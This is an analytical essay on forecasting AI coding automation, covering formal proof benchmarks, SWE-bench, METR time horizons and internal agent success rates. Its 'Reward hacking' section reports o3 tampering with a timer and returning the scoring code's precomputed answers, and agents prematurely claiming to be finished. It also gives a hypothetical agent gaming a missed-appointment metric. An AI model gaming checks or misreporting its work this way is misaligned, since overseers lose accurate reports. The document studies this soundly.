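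After the 2025 contests, some forecasters concluded that the olympiad result was more informative about real-world work than the ICPC win. A contest program either passes the tests or fails, so developers can train a model on simple automatic rewards, but for many important tasks nobody can write such a reward by hand. Graders judge an olympiad proof by reading it, and every step must be valid, so a correct final answer isn't enough. If AI can reach the limits of human ability on this kind of work, then it can learn from a fuzzier signal of correctness, which is the only kind that much real work provides. OpenAI made a similar point in its announcement, calling olympiad proofs hard to verify and saying that progress on them required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards".

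Commenters on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* replied that a proof isn't hard to verify in the sense that matters. Experts agree about an olympiad proof within a few hours, and in principle anyone can check it by translating it into Lean. By "hard to verify" the commenters meant things like an AI agent's conduct in messy real situations, or questions on which experts still disagree after years. On this view, OpenAI had moved one step, from answers that a program can grade to answers that specialists can grade reliably.

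OpenAI also didn't explain how it trained the model. Formal proofs may have played a part, or the method may have worked only because mathematics has definite right answers. One commenter argued that if AlphaProof, a mathematics-only system, could do well at the olympiad, a good score there is weak evidence of general ability. That is a fair point about the score, but the forecasters' argument was about the training signal, which for AlphaProof came from Lean.

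The objection about method is harder to answer, and later results only partly help. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean code, so OpenAI had some other way of telling good proofs from bad ones. That check must have been fairly strict. If the model finds a right proof for one problem in ten and writes a plausible wrong one for the rest, then for 90% of the accepted proofs to be right, the check can pass at most about one wrong proof in eighty. Three withdrawals out of 722 suggest that it worked well, though specialists have had only two months to look for mistakes. These results don't show what the model learned from, because a model that practiced on Lean and then wrote in ordinary language would produce the same record. The small-model experiment by Yin and colleagues gives clearer evidence on this point, because it trained one copy of a model on another model's judgments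 of conversation, and that copy improved a great deal at conversation.

For software, it matters how far competent judges agree. Two experienced engineers will usually agree on whether a proposed change introduces a bug, and often on whether the code is readable. Training against judgments like these looks feasible after the mathematics results. But no amount of expertise lets an engineer work out whether the owner of the physiotherapy clinic would mind one patient reserving every Monday morning, and the owner may not know either until it happens.

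The 2025 proofs are also an early sign that training neglects qualities that aren't scored. OpenAI apologized for its model's odd style, and readers found the proofs terse and only half grammatical. Olympiad graders award points for valid arguments, so the score did not reward clear writing. The equivalent failure in software would be code that passes every check but that nobody can maintain.

### Programs with proofs

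Lean can check programs as well as mathematics, because a statement like "for every input, this program's output has a certain property" can be stated and proved as a theorem. Such a proof covers every input, while tests try only some. Engineers call a program formally verified when someone has proved that it meets a formal specification.

For the clinic's booking site, the rule that two patients can't have the same slot might read:

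for all bookings a and b, if slot(a) = slot(b), then a = b

A site that refuses every booking satisfies this rule. A second rule, that a request for a free slot must succeed, excludes that site but still allows one patient to book every Monday. Each rule is easy to write once somebody has thought of it.

AI has recently become good at proving programs correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proving. Adding an English description made no significant difference, as one would expect if the formal specification already defines correctness completely. This is a clear contrast with ordinary engineering, where an English description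 is often the only specification.

Ganguly and colleagues collected later results in Lean and added their own:

| Benchmark | Earlier result | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 programming tasks | 4.9% (May 2025) | 100% |
| NTP4VC, 600 conditions from industrial software | 3.0% (January 2026) | 99.5% |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | 62.3% (March 2026) | 100% |
| CLEVER, 161 programming tasks | 54.0% (March 2026) | 79.0% of the 143 usable tasks |

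The comparison slightly favors the later system, because the October figures also count tasks where it proved the claim false, as it did nine times on NTP4VC. Even this published benchmark, drawn from real software, contained false formal claims, which a proof system exposed.

Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test. An AI wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated the Rust into Lean, and another AI wrote formal claims about each translated program. The claims are about the program as a computer would run it, so a proof must handle details that a mathematician would ignore. For example, the formula (a + b)/2 for the average of two numbers is correct on paper. But a machine that stores numbers in 32 bits can hold nothing larger than about 4.3 billion, so the program fails when it adds two inputs of 3 billion. A proof has to show that this never happens.

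The prover that had nearly finished PutnamBench proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 of these claims, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of claims about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which specify what a function requires and guarantees. Coding was easier, with 86.8% of the puzzles producing a program that passed its tests and was successfully translated. Ganguly and colleagues can generate as many of these tasks as their computing budget allows, and they propose using them for reinforcement learning. Models could then practice verified programming endlessly, as they can board games, and couldn't earn rewards by exploiting weak tests.

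If the model wrote its own specifications, it could still earn the reward by writing weak ones. Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by having a separate agent write each specification before the prover sees it. But that agent reads the finished program as well as the original problem, so its specification may describe what the program does, including any bugs, instead of what it should do.

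### How much engineering proofs can reach

Full verification suits software whose correct behavior can be defined briefly and without reference to the program, such as encryption libraries, compilers and programs that read standard file formats. It also suits changes meant to preserve behavior, such as rewriting old code in a newer language or making it faster, because the old program serves as the specification. Companies do a lot of that work. Proving that two large programs always behave alike is hard, but given the speed of recent progress, it is reasonable to expect AI to do it soon.

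Working inside an existing project is a harder test than solving a self-contained puzzle. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks of self-contained tasks from Dalek Bench, where a model must repair incomplete proofs in an existing Lean project, using the project's own definitions and leaving the trusted specification unchanged. The benchmarks that AI has nearly finished mostly consist of self-contained tasks. The harder test by Ganguly and colleagues is also narrow, because it covers only single functions that keep no data between calls, whereas a booking system consists largely of stored data that many users change at once.

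Most business software also falls outside full verification, because its specification would have to define terms such as patient, cancellation and late fee, and nobody outside the company would check those definitions. In mathematics, a wrong definition usually makes a famous theorem false, so a successful proof is evidence that the definitions are right, as with Axiom's classification. Business software lacks this safeguard, because proving that code follows a wrong late-fee rule is as easy as proving that it follows the right one.

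Proofs can still cover parts of such a system. An engineer could prove that no patient can read another's records, and leave the look of the booking page to the owner. Such proofs would make it safer to accept AI-written code without reading it.

The gain is limited, though. Suppose engineers spend 20% of their hours deciding what the software should do and writing it down precisely, and AI does everything else instantly and with proofs. The work would then go five times as fast, well short of the twentyfold speed-up that Kokotajlo associates with the Automated Coder. To reach twentyfold, AI would also have to do most of the specifying. It can already turn a complete problem statement into Lean, as Axiom's prover does, but clients' requests, unlike contest problems and open conjectures, usually don't have a settled meaning.

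## Tasks from real code repositories

Games, contest puzzles and theorems lie outside ordinary software engineering, so a forecaster who relies on them has to argue that software engineering will progress at a similar pace. A trend measured on repairs to working code needs much less argument, because the tasks are software engineering and the models are the ones companies use for it. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from bug reports in public code, and METR's time horizon, which rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

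### How a bug report becomes a test

Many programmers keep their projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, where users report bugs as "issues". A developer who fixes a bug submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Good developers include tests that would have caught the bug.

Researchers at Princeton and Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each repair and discarded any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

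One task comes from Astropy, a library of tools for astronomers. Astropy lets users combine simple formulas into larger ones, and it has a function that reports which outputs depend on which inputs. A user joined two straight-line formulas, and the function correctly reported that each output depended only on its own input. When the same pair was part of a larger formula, the function reported that both outputs depended on both inputs. The user posted the code and both results and asked whether this was a bug or a misunderstanding.

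A model attempting the task gets the user's text and a copy of Astropy from before the repair, but not the new tests. It first has to find the function that assembles the table, in a library with hundreds of files. The fault is in one line. Where part of the formula already has its own table, the code should copy that table into the result, but it fills the space with ones. The developers replaced `1` with `right`, the variable that holds that table. The grader applies the model's change, which can differ from the developers' repair, and runs the developers' tests. Two tests that used to fail must pass, and 13 that used to pass must still pass.

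The tables in this issue are a nearly complete specification, but other issues leave out something the tests require. In a task from Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`. The developers chose that name while making the repair, and it does not appear in the issue. A model can repair the fault correctly and still fail the tests because it picked another name.

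### From 2% to a full benchmark

The best model at SWE-bench's release, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each fix in one go, from files that a search program had selected. By the spring of 2024, agents that could open files, run code and correct themselves solved about 13%.

OpenAI then paid 93 professional developers to examine 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 38% for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a valid fix. In August 2024 OpenAI published 500 tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The developers judged that all but 45 of these would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

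| Benchmark | Date | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Claude 2 | 2% |
| SWE-bench | Spring 2024 | First agents | about 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 94% |
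| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 56% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 78% |

Progress on Verified slowed in late 2025, and OpenAI traced the slowdown to faulty tasks rather than to limits in the models. In February 2026 it stopped reporting Verified scores and published an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them, or about 82 tasks. A system that solved every other task in the set and failed those 82 would score about 84%.

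OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. The repositories are public and many of the repairs are years old. For some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the developers' own repair or exact details of the problem from memory. This makes scores above 84% hard to interpret. A model can pass a test that depends on an unstated name by knowing the project's conventions, which is a real engineering skill, or by remembering the answer. The tests are also sometimes too lenient. Stronger tests written by Yu and colleagues rejected about a fifth of the patches that the original tests had accepted.

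OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, Scale took some tasks from startups' private code and the rest from projects whose licenses discourage companies from reusing the code. When the benchmark was released, the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks but only 15–18% of those from the startups.

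Scale's staff also added a list of requirements to each issue, along with the names the tests rely on. This prevents failures like the one in the Pylint task, but it means the staff have already done part of the engineer's job, which is to work out what the person who reported the fault wants.

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23% to 78% in seven months, whereas the best score on Verified took a year to rise from 33% to 75%. Scores on such benchmarks approach the maximum as models pass through the range of difficulty the makers chose, so the date when that happens is weak evidence of when AI will be able to do the rest of the job. Forecasters need a scale that can still measure progress after models have solved one set of tasks.

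### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed such a scale, which rates a model by how long people typically need for tasks that it completes with 50% probability. When METR announced the measure, it explained that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. Longer tasks should therefore be harder for them.

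The tasks, 170 at first and 228 since January 2026, range from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures each task's length. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one, two and four hours give the task a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

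The model then makes six attempts at each task. METR checks the runs for reward hacking and re-scores any in which the model cheated. METR doesn't count the time the model takes.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log odds drop each time the task doubles in length. The odds are even when the right side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

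The two readings can be far apart. METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares these figures with earlier models'. Those two horizons fix the curve at α ≈ 4.0 and β ≈ 0.57, which predicts success on about 85% of 15-minute tasks, two-thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Extrapolated further, the curve puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the answer.

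A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, but the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group. The task times come from people METR likens to new hires or freelancers with little prior context, who need longer than someone who already knows the project.

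### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's first data, published in March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares doubling times on the old and new sets:

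| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.6 for a doubling time of 196 days and 17 for 89 days, so the choice of starting year matters a lot.

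Some of the difference between the columns comes from the change in tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is natural when the pool is updated without a rigid selection rule.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR published a further update in November 2026, with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which draws on reporting by The Information. This is roughly tenfold growth a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January data, had estimated. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a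 sizable share of AI companies' spending on computing. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown, although a single rate fitted to several years of models could hide a recent one.

### The latest horizons

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
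| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows use the January 2026 tasks, which is why GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the original measurement. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the test. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model solves nearly everything, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is close to or beyond that of the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate substantially.

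METR had anticipated this. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The longer tasks in the November update extended the range. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If the uncertainty were proportionally as large as for Opus 4.5, a 40-hour horizon would have an interval of roughly 21 to 91 hours. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours is nearly three doublings in at most a year. This is consistent with a doubling time of about four months or less, although METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

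### Human time as a ruler

METR's curve is based on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's own data. They replaced the logarithm of human time (log₂ t) in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for all 26 models, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it. Average difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold.

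To check that the new curve wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The curve's predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

This affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because GPT-4's horizon lies inside the flat stretch and the horizons of leading models since early 2025 lie above it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, which they didn't convert to minutes, nearly match METR's published points after rescaling. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability, but reading its early points as minutes is a mistake. But difficulty may not rise at the same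 rate among the much longer tasks in the November update, and a new flat stretch there would make horizons jump without much change in the models.

In a METR research note that Nguyen and Fithian discuss, Barry gave all models the same β and got better predictions than with a separate β for each. With a shared β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so both horizons must double at the same pace. Barry also tried flexible curves, which did no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because each model was fitted separately. METR also compared shapes for the trend over time. For models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its published horizons.

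Repeated runs by one model at the same task give less information than independent runs would. If the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 41,629 runs for the original tasks and 24,008 for the revised ones in METR's public data. It warns that the two releases share 155 tasks and so don't confirm each other independently.

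The human times are uncertain as well. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the chart with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were off by as much as two people usually differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

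An error that multiplies every human time by the same number does not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by that number too. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical engineer, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. If a task that takes a typical engineer ten times as long were recorded as taking only eight times as long, the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one.

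A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only six tasks that take people between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR's larger set reduces the problem. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a website of mathematical programming puzzles. It concludes that a horizon summarizes performance on one benchmark and depends on the type of task and the people used for comparison.

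*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal intervals, as degrees Celsius do. If so, nobody can say whether AI improves "exponentially" in any deep sense. Forecasters don't need to settle that question if the trend stays regular and the target event corresponds to some point on the scale. The second condition is more doubtful, since Lifland and colleagues don't think any finite horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder.

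### How close a precedent

The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this assessment before criticizing the graph. Judged by the seven questions for a precedent, repository tasks and METR's suite have clear advantages over games, contests and formal proof. The tasks are software work, and the companies trying to automate engineering are spending money and computing power on these skills, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess whether the pace of a specialized Go program would carry over to a coding agent.

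Training tasks are also plentiful, because developers can make them from merged pull requests, as SWE-bench did for its test tasks. This helps explain the fast progress, but scores may rise faster than skills that models don't practice this way.

Neither SWE-bench nor METR's tasks cover work that is both long and heavily dependent on context, such as a month-long change to a company's own system. SWE-bench places the model in a large existing project, but most of its repairs take an engineer under an hour. METR's tasks are much longer, but METR designs them to be self-contained so that someone unfamiliar with the project can do them.

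Neither SWE-bench scores nor time horizons have an endpoint like beating the world chess champion. A perfect SWE-bench score doesn't correspond to any particular level of human performance, and a time horizon can grow indefinitely. This class therefore gives forecasters a rate of progress, but not a measured time to reach an endpoint.

The most serious weakness is how the tasks were selected. The SWE-bench researchers kept about one pull request in 40, all with tests that could tell a repaired program from a broken one. METR chooses tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score. Wei noticed the same preference for checkable tasks in popular benchmarks generally, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it leaves out messy real work even within computer science. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on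 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues began to address this in the November update by adding more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse than people on some that call for judgment.

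## Software work that automatic tests do not capture

SWE-bench and METR's suite leave out tasks that can't be graded automatically, which make up a lot of ordinary engineering. A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons to the Automated Coder assumes that AI improves about as fast on those tasks as on the ones in the benchmarks. There was little evidence about this assumption until 2026, when OpenAI and Google began publishing internal figures.

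### One vague request

Suppose the physiotherapy clinic's booking site has been running for a few months, and the owner writes: "Too many patients don't turn up. Can the site remind them?" An engineer could have reminders working in an afternoon, but first somebody has to decide:

- whether to send a text, which costs money, or an email, which many people ignore
- whether to send it a week ahead, while the clinic can still refill the slot, or the day before, when the patient is more likely to remember
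- whether the message names the treatment, since a colleague may see the patient's phone
- what to send a parent who has booked three children under one number
- whether patients can cancel by replying, and whether they then owe the late fee
- who gets the freed slot
- whether to bother the patients who always come

Once somebody has chosen to send the message 24 hours ahead, a test can confirm that it goes out then, but not that 24 hours was a good choice. The closest thing to a check on that choice is the number of missed appointments, which takes months to collect and also depends on the weather and school holidays. Part of an engineer's skill is knowing which questions to ask. A good engineer would ask the owner about the late fee but decide the wording for the parent without asking.

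### What agents finish inside AI companies

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that AI time horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-verify tasks than on METR's suite, up from the factor of four he had earlier expected. He also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that horizons are about 40 to 60 times longer on easy-to-verify coding tasks than on ordinary work at AI companies.

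Greenblatt also tried to automate small research projects in AI safety. The agents completed work that would take a person a day to a few weeks, provided it was fairly straightforward. The biggest obstacle was their poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices or mistook weak results for good ones. He often compensated by having them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which involved a lot of low-value work.

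OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, similarly estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

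OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, describes how the company made such estimates at the time. An AI classifier examined each session, estimated how long the task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The outcomes of vague tasks are probably the hardest to determine, so the published success rates may be somewhat too high for them.

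Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices changed over the year. The table overstates the improvement if they learned to hand over what agents do well, and understates it if they began handing over harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate a change in ability.

Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Serving code has to coordinate many machines, and Greenblatt considers such systems much harder to build by trial and error. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from slow and expensive checks rather than vague requests.

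Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That is too harsh, because the 75% includes tasks that agents finished after one hint from a person. Such help was common in the September data, where more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI announced in the same September report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the table, since the intern has well-defined tasks and human direction, but the Automated Coder will have to work without either.

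The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical and the group was small, but the question comes close to the definition of the Automated Coder, for which the answer would have to be all the engineers.

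Anthropic's figures are harder to compare. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the prompts were less precise than a benchmark's. However, the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November update included tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also writes that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These statements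 are in some tension, but perhaps the best designs are worth discussing and still not good enough to use.

Either way, the models improved on a task that nobody can grade automatically. How fast they improved is much less clear, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is unknown. A forecaster therefore can't compute a doubling time for judgment as METR does for coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

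Greenblatt thinks that judgment improves substantially more slowly than general ability. His tentative explanation is that judgment comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, which advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Reinforcement learning improves judgment mainly in the domains where a model practices. If he is right, the doubling time for the vaguest work would be closer to a year than to four months. He also expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, so he thought the pace could change.

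### Code that passes its tests and still isn't wanted

METR has twice compared the results of automatic tests with maintainers' judgments of whether they would accept a change. In 2025 it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people a little over an hour on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. Even the code that passed needed about half an hour of further work, because it lacked tests or documentation or was badly written.

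A larger study followed in March 2026, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without relying on the automatic grade. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. After METR corrected for this, the share of AI patches they would merge was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate. That share also rose more slowly than the pass rate, by nearly ten percentage points a year, though METR was less confident in this finding.

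The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, which had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, whereas human contributors usually fix their patches after getting comments. Some of the problems reviewers found, such as code that ignores the project's conventions, are easy to correct once pointed out. The study is therefore stronger evidence that passing tests overstates usefulness than that agents can't produce acceptable code.

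Other researchers have built benchmarks in which the requirements change. SlopCodeBench, from early 2026, has 20 problems divided into 93 stages. Each stage adds requirements, and the agent has to extend its own earlier code, so a poor design at the start makes later stages harder. None of the 11 models tested completed any problem, and the best passed 17% of the stages. The code grew more verbose in about 90% of the runs, and its structure got worse in 80%. SWE-CI, another benchmark from that spring, takes agents through changes that real projects made over an average of 233 days. Most models broke something that had worked before in more than three quarters of the tasks.

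Leading models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are out of date. The pattern is still informative, because tangled code that passes the current tests causes problems only when a later request requires changing it, and benchmarks that end after one request can't detect those problems. But even in this benchmark, each new requirement is fully stated and comes with tests, unlike the clinic owner's requests.

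### Whether developers work faster

Another way to measure usefulness is to time people with and without AI. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects with high standards that they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. Similar models were by then solving about half of SWE-bench Verified, but this ability did not save the developers time in these projects.

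METR began a second trial that August, with more developers, and reported on it in February 2026. The developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither result was distinguishable from no effect. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 for the speed-up comes from the 4%, since 1/0.96 is about 1.04. METR thought the true effect was probably larger, because the trial missed some of the cases where AI saved the most time. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help.

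A newer design avoids that problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. This ratio compares two models, so it does not measure how much AI helps compared with working alone. The task was also very easy to check, because anyone can time a script.

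The same limitation applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI cautions that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. So there is good evidence from 2026 of a large speed-up on work where progress is measured numerically, but only weak evidence of a speed-up of any size on other work.

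### Reward hacking

AI typically fails at vague work by reward hacking. Suppose the clinic's owner asks an agent to reduce missed appointments and gives it access to the records. The agent could make the site cancel every booking that a patient doesn't confirm. Missed appointments would fall almost to zero, as the owner asked, but some patients would arrive to find another person in their slot.

In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, against under 1% on METR's general suite. METR thought the likely reason was that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, o3 returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and tampered with the timer. Greenblatt describes a milder form of this in his own long projects, where agents tend to say they are finished before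 trying the harder improvements. He suspects that some of what looks like stupidity comes from badly chosen rewards in training.

Undetected reward hacking counts as success, so any automatic measure of vague work is likely to overstate the AI's performance. This includes OpenAI's classifier, since a model that misleads a user about what it has done may well mislead another model reading the same session. The maintainers in METR's merge studies are harder to fool, but their time is expensive, which is why those studies are small.

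### Whether the gap is growing

If the gap between checkable and ordinary work is constant, it would delay the Automated Coder by a fixed time, but if the gap is widening, extrapolating from METR's chart would be misleading. Naam argues that it is widening every month. He used OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks inside the companies to find their models' 80% horizons, then estimated each model's horizon on METR's suite from its score on Epoch AI's general index. The estimated horizon on METR's suite was 33 times the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

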